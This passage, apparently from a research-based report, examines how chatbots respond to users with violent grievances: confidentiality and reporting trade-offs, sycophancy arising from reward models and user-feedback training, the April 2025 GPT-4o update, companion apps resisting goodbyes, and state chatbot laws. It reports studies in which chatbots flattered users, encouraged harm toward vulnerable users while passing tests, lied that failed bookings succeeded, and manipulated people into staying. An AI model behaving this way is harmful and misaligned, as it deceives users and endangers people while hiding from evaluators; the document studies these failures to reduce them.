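If conversation prevents 10% of attacks and reporting prevents another 20%, reporting is worthwhile unless more than two thirds of would-be attackers fall silent. If conversation prevents 20% and reporting another 5%, reporting does more harm than good once more than a fifth fall silent. Nobody knows the real values. This calculation also leaves out the harm to innocent people and the chance that someone who leaves will switch to a worse chatbot.

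The formula does show that the case for secrecy depends on how good the conversation is. Confidentiality is worth protecting if the chatbot calms people and gets them to reconsider. If it agrees with their grievances and so raises the risk, c is negative, and there is little reason to protect their willingness to confide in it. A company can't consistently defend private conversations as a way to prevent violence if it lets its chatbot approve of revenge.

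A company could avoid some loss of trust by stating plainly that venting, dark jokes and unwanted thoughts do not lead to a report, and that a credible plan to hurt a particular person may. People are probably more afraid of a rule they have to guess at than of one they have read. The chatbot could give the same explanation if the warehouse worker asks who will see his messages, but it should not promise secrecy that the company will not keep. A determined attacker would learn to keep quiet, though he could already guess that he should, and people who are still undecided would have less reason to hide their thoughts.

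### When nobody else hears

Even if a chatbot handles a private conversation well, there is also the drawback that nobody else hears it. In 2002 the US Secret Service and Department of Education published a study of 37 school attacks. In 81% of them, at least one other person, usually a friend, schoolmate or sibling, had known that the attacker was thinking about or planning it. In a later Secret Service study of 67 averted school plots, fellow students were the ones who most often noticed and reported the danger. Friends can't be relied on to prevent an attack, as the 37 cases show, but they are often the only people who hear anything beforehand.

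A teenager who tells a chatbot about his violent thoughts instead of telling a person has told nobody who could speak to a teacher or go to his house. Other users can see and report threatening posts on social media, but only the company can see most conversations with a chatbot. Talking to the chatbot may also make him less inclined to tell anyone else. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who had discussed a problem with an agreeable chatbot felt more strongly that they had talked about it enough.

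However, in the 2025 survey of American adults, only 21% of those who had seriously thought about shooting someone had told anybody. For the rest, talking to a chatbot could be the first time they disclose these thoughts. The overall effect depends on how many people tell a chatbot instead of a friend and how many would otherwise have told no one, and no study has counted either group.

A chatbot can reduce the loss by treating each disclosure as a reason to involve another person, with the user's agreement if possible. When the warehouse worker writes "I might", it could ask who else knows how bad things have got. If he names a friend on the same shift, it could help him write a two-line message saying that he is not safe to be alone with Mark on Friday and asking if they could swap. The friend knows both men, can see the worker's face and can be there on Friday. If the worker refuses to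 tell anyone and begins to describe what he will do on Friday, the company has a much stronger reason to have a person read the conversation that night.

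## Limiting agreement and engagement in training and product design

By the time the warehouse worker writes "I might", the company has few good options left. Months earlier, its engineers made more influential choices that affect how many people reach that point: which replies to reward in training, what the chatbot would remember and how it would respond to a goodbye.

### How ratings teach a chatbot to agree

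In post-training, raters' choices usually influence the chatbot through a second model, called the reward model. Engineers train it on many thousands of these choices to predict which reply people will prefer. The chatbot then writes replies to new messages, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more common. If raters choose agreement slightly more often, the reward model will score it slightly higher, and repeated training can turn that small difference into a habit of agreeing.

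*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether human raters prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, using preference data that Anthropic had collected. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then estimated how much each feature affected a reply's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also preferred truthful replies. When the researchers selected replies that scored well with the reward model used to train Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

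Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) later showed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training makes the problem worse when agreeing replies to a particular message score higher on average than correcting ones. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score for 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring reply from larger batches made the chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest.

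*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' general preference for agreement is weak, and often strongest when the user is right. But the datasets differed sharply on moral and interpersonal claims that an AI grader judged invalid, the category closest to "he deserves to get hurt". In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own messages, the winning reply was more agreeable than the losing one 23 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. In Community Alignment, a dataset researchers designed to capture diverse values, the gap was −2 points. The difference between the datasets fits an earlier suggestion by Shapira and colleagues that people reward agreement more when they wrote the message themselves, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

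Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write marking instructions for values such as supportiveness, and these instructions rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that challenged the user. A small model trained on such instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of its replies, compared with 36.9% under instructions that favoured the opposite values. The difference is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce one. Still, a developer who asks a judge to reward "support" should specify that this means validating feelings, not endorsing revenge.

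### When the user gives the marks

A company can also train a chatbot on its users' reactions, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This feedback is free and plentiful, but it may come from the person whom agreement harms. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this kind of training with simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, steal or be violent, and rated it highly for supporting them. The chatbot behaved well at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging them and sometimes advising them on how to do it.

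The researchers then made only 2% of the users reward harmful support. These users' background notes implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged them to do harm and gave nearly everyone else sound advice. It learned to treat the two groups differently because doing so earned the highest marks, though nobody had instructed it to look for vulnerable people. The result held even when the notes did not describe anyone as gullible.

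Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change, probably because they contained few messages like those from the 2%. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the model's scores on these tests but did little to reduce the behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. With this filter, a ticket-booking chatbot stopped lying that failed bookings had gone through and instead began talking users out of their trips.

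A language model played the users and rated the responses, so the study shows what this kind of training can cause but not how often it does so. The chatbots were also small by today's standards. But if even a few real users reward a chatbot for supporting a plan to hurt someone, a company that trains on their feedback could end up with a model that supports such plans and still passes its tests.

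### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users and validated their doubts, "fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how GPT-4o used memory and recent data. Each change had looked helpful when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

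OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. Asking users whether they liked the model would probably not have revealed the problem, because a model that agrees too much is likely to do well on that question.

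OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after the release and restored the old version over the following day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before every launch, let some users try new versions early, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block a release over bad behaviour even if users' ratings were good. This last commitment is the most valuable because it means good ratings alone can't justify a release. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so we don't know how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The company also didn't report whether any users became angrier.

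### Keeping people talking

Sycophancy and engagement optimisation often occur together, since people are more willing to return to a chatbot that agrees with them, but either can occur without the other. Training a model on examples of warm writing can make it sycophantic, even if the training uses no data on how long users stay. An app that answers a goodbye with "No, you're not going" may keep the user talking without agreeing with them.

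In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and two colleagues tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with an app and then said goodbye, 200 times for each app. Five of the apps tried to delay the user in 37% of cases on average, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. They most often suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the app needed the user, or hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, Flourish, which its makers designed for wellbeing, never tried to delay the user, so a companion app doesn't have to do this.

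The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds on average. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. Curiosity explained the effect of that message, and annoyance partly explained why people wrote more after all the manipulative farewells. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. Such farewells are a bad way to treat someone who has spent the evening angry with his supervisor and has decided to go to bed.

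People's liking for a friendly chatbot can also fade while their attachment grows. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking version might, for example, claim to have feelings or confide in the user. At the first session, people found these versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than versions that avoided relationships, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Yet people were sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended than with the other versions, and this difference grew over the month.

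In a study by Kirk and colleagues, about 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less while becoming sadder about parting from it. The researchers estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version rather than an avoiding one. After a month, the relationship-seeking versions had not measurably improved people's emotional health or reduced their loneliness. Participants who talked about emotional subjects had very slightly worse emotional health afterward than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). The participants were ordinary adults, and the study did not concern violence. But it does show that ratings from a single conversation, which developers commonly use for training, overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking chatbot later.

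OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also treats people returning daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. This is better than counting minutes, but a man who came back every night for a month to complain about Mark would still count as finding it useful. Companion apps have a more direct incentive to keep people engaged, since most of those De Freitas tested earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases.

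### How large a penalty has to be

One remedy is to subtract points in training whenever a reply endorses harm. In a hypothetical example, users rate replies from 0 to 1. They give an average of 0.9 to a reply agreeing that Ben deserves to get hurt, and 0.7 to one that acknowledges the anger and offers another interpretation. The second reply scores higher only if the penalty for endorsing harm is more than 0.2.

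The developer also needs a program to detect endorsements, and it will miss some. If it catches 60% of them, the average penalty is only 0.6p, so p must exceed 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.33. It may also flag some good replies by mistake. If c is the share of endorsements it catches and f the share of reframing replies it wrongly flags, the condition becomes

p > 0.2 ÷ (c − f)

| Endorsements caught | Reframing replies wrongly flagged | The penalty must exceed |
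|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.40 |
| 60% | 40% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 60% | No penalty is large enough |

The detector is likely to raise false alarms if it has learned to recognise agreement in general. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training set for sycophancy detectors in which 29% of the acceptable replies agreed with a user who was right. A detector that had learned only to spot agreement would wrongly flag those replies. A developer could likewise include many acceptable replies that sympathise warmly with an angry person but reject the harm.

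A penalty that only just cancels the reward advantage of endorsing harm leaves the chatbot endorsing it as often as before this stage of training. In the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by e^(s × g), where g is its advantage in reward and s is how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose that 10% of replies endorsed harm beforehand, s is 10, and g is 0.2 without a penalty. Training then raises the share to about 45%. If endorsements are detected perfectly, a penalty of 0.2 keeps the share at 10%, and a penalty of 0.4 cuts it to about 1.5%.

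All these figures assume that the detector misses endorsements at random. In practice, it would probably catch "he has it coming" and miss "some people only learn one way". Training would then favour the second kind of sentence, which would keep its full 0.9 however large the penalty was. Something similar happened in Williams's study, where the filtered chatbot stopped lying and began dissuading people from travelling instead. People would therefore have to keep reading the highest-scoring replies and retraining the detector on the endorsements it missed. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting points for agreement reduced sycophancy.

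### Removing approval from the reward

A simpler change is to ignore user approval and session length whenever someone talks about violence. Williams's experiments and the GPT-4o episode support this, although neither tested it directly. This would lose some useful information, because a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong. Developers could ask independent raters to judge these conversations instead, preferably with advice from people who work with violent clients. That would be slow and expensive, and the raters would have to read distressing material.

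The larger difficulty is deciding which conversations to include. Stein-Erik Soelberg's published conversations contained accusations against his mother but no threats, so a filter for violent language would have missed them. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting often spread to others. A chatbot that learned to side with users in ordinary quarrels might do the same when a quarrel turned violent. It would be safer to give user approval less weight in all conversations about conflict between the user and someone else, and no weight once the user mentions hurting that person.

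### Long conversations and memory

*DelusionEval*'s results suggest that starting a new conversation might make a chatbot firmer, but length alone may not be the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a long conversation before a new message and measured how often 14 models agreed when they should not have. A technical conversation about mathematics, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.5 percentage points, while one that revealed details of a person's life and opinions raised it by about 2. If the content of a conversation causes the problem, a summary could carry the problem into the next conversation.

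The wording of that summary would therefore matter. "Mark is trying to force the user out" states a suspicion as fact. A better version would be "The user believes Mark is trying to force him out, has not asked anyone about the rota, and said on Tuesday that he might hit him", which keeps the claim, the gap in the evidence and the warning sign. Nobody seems to have tested whether such summaries make a chatbot firmer. Deleting the whole conversation would make the man tell the story again from the beginning, which is the repetition a chatbot should be trying to avoid.

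The evidence on memory between conversations is mixed. In Bhattacharjee's tests, adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and a profile of somebody else made little difference. But Kirk and colleagues found that access to earlier chats had almost no effect on how attached people became or how they felt. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it generally does. Memory may affect what a chatbot writes more than how people feel about it, but neither Bhattacharjee nor Kirk and colleagues looked at grievances.

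Forgetting every grievance would be dangerous, because a chatbot needs some memory to notice that a user is talking about the same man for the tenth night. A company could keep the threats, dates and names that its safety systems need, while leaving descriptions such as "hates his supervisor, who bullies him" out of the profile that shapes everyday replies. Because a record of people's worst moments puts their privacy at risk, the company should delete it after a fixed period and tell users that it exists.

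### Breaks, goodbyes and release tests

In August 2025 ChatGPT began to show gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions. Research on distraction gives some reason to think a pause would help an angry person, but there seem to be no trials of such reminders with people who want to hurt someone. A timed reminder can also come at a bad moment. One at 9.45 might have interrupted the warehouse worker just as he was deciding whether to answer a direct question. A chatbot could instead suggest stopping when he repeats himself, and ask what he will do for the rest of the evening.

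A chatbot should accept an ordinary goodbye at once, since users lose nothing by leaving and the company loses only the extra minutes of use. The exception is when someone has just said that he is going to hurt a person tonight. A question about his safety or another person's is then justified, and a rule against delaying tactics should allow it because its purpose is not to keep him using the product.

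Companies also need release tests that run over many turns, since a chatbot can become less firm as a conversation goes on. Williams's findings suggest also running the same conversation with an independent user and a dependent one and comparing the replies. The tests should also include a user who resists correction. Without any added profile, Bhattacharjee's 14 models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who welcomed it. These tests take longer and need a simulated user who reacts believably. They would also have to include people who are only venting, or a developer could pass them by making the chatbot lecture everyone.

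### Whether correction makes a chatbot cold

Critics of such measures worry that a chatbot trained to disagree will lose the warmth that makes people confide in it. There is some evidence of a trade-off between warmth and accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the replies in a set of real conversations to make them warmer and trained five models on the results. On questions with known answers, the warm models were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the difference was 11 points.

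The difference was also larger when users said they were sad (11.9 points), but anger had no significant effect. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer who tested only refusals would have missed the problem. Three models trained on colder versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth, not the extra training, was responsible.

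Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three smaller models on similar conversations without changing the tone, and the models still became less reliable on many tests, often at least as much as the warm versions. They then built a training set that matched the tone to the task, with warm replies for emotional support and firm ones where the user was pressing for agreement. This did less damage, and one model's rate of resisting sycophancy rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, though it still gave way more than 90% of the time.

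Both results can be right. Consistently warm training examples may teach a model to avoid contradiction, while other kinds of retraining can damage a small model in different ways. Neither result shows that a warm reply must agree with the user. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, warmth did not change how self-righteous people became, and in Nils and Rimé's, sympathy did not weaken the effect of offering another view. Developers should therefore train models on examples that combine sympathy with disagreement, such as "That sounds humiliating, and hurting Ben would still be wrong."

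The worry about preaching is better founded. If developers penalize only the endorsement of harm, a chatbot could avoid every penalty by telling angry people that violence is never the answer. Developers should therefore penalize needless lectures too. The independent raters could first reject any reply that endorses harm and then choose the most useful of the rest, so that a short, sympathetic reply ranks above a lecture. They could also penalize a chatbot for repeating a correction that the user has already heard and answered.

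Others object that a company should not decide which opinions its chatbot may share. That objection is strong when the company penalises agreement about politics, religion or who was right in a quarrel, where it may be mistaken, but much weaker when the penalty covers only approval of hurting a particular person. The user can still say what he likes, write a violent novel or describe a revenge fantasy, and the chatbot can still agree that he was badly treated. Some cases will remain hard. A woman who says she would hit her violent husband if he attacked her again is talking about self-defence, and it would be unjust to treat her as a threat. Developers should include messages like hers among the examples that the detector must not flag.

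### What companion-chatbot laws require

Several American states now regulate companion chatbots. California's SB 243 requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human and, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), to enforce periodic breaks for minors. New York passed a law in 2025. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington passed laws in 2026, and that New York and Washington require long conversations to include a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to an AI.

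The Oregon and Washington laws, which take effect in January 2027, go further on engagement (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). Washington's law restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" for minors. Examples from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, include imitating a romantic partner and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. According to Morgan Lewis (2026), emotional dependency and manipulation were among the main risks that concerned legislators in both states.

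These rules would do little for the warehouse worker. He is an adult, and he complains for only 40 minutes a night, too short a time to trigger a three-hour reminder. He also may not be using a companion app. A third of the British adults in Kirk's trial had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and most of them had used general-purpose chatbots. Whether a state's law covers those chatbots depends on how it defines a companion.

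Like California's law, the other laws MultiState describes appear to require crisis procedures only for suicide and self-harm. A company could probably comply with these laws while its chatbot agreed that Mark deserved to be hurt. Legislators could address part of this problem by requiring operators to test how their chatbots respond to threats against other people and to publish the results. They could also protect adults from chatbots that try to keep them talking after they say goodbye. Neither change would require a company to report anyone to the police.
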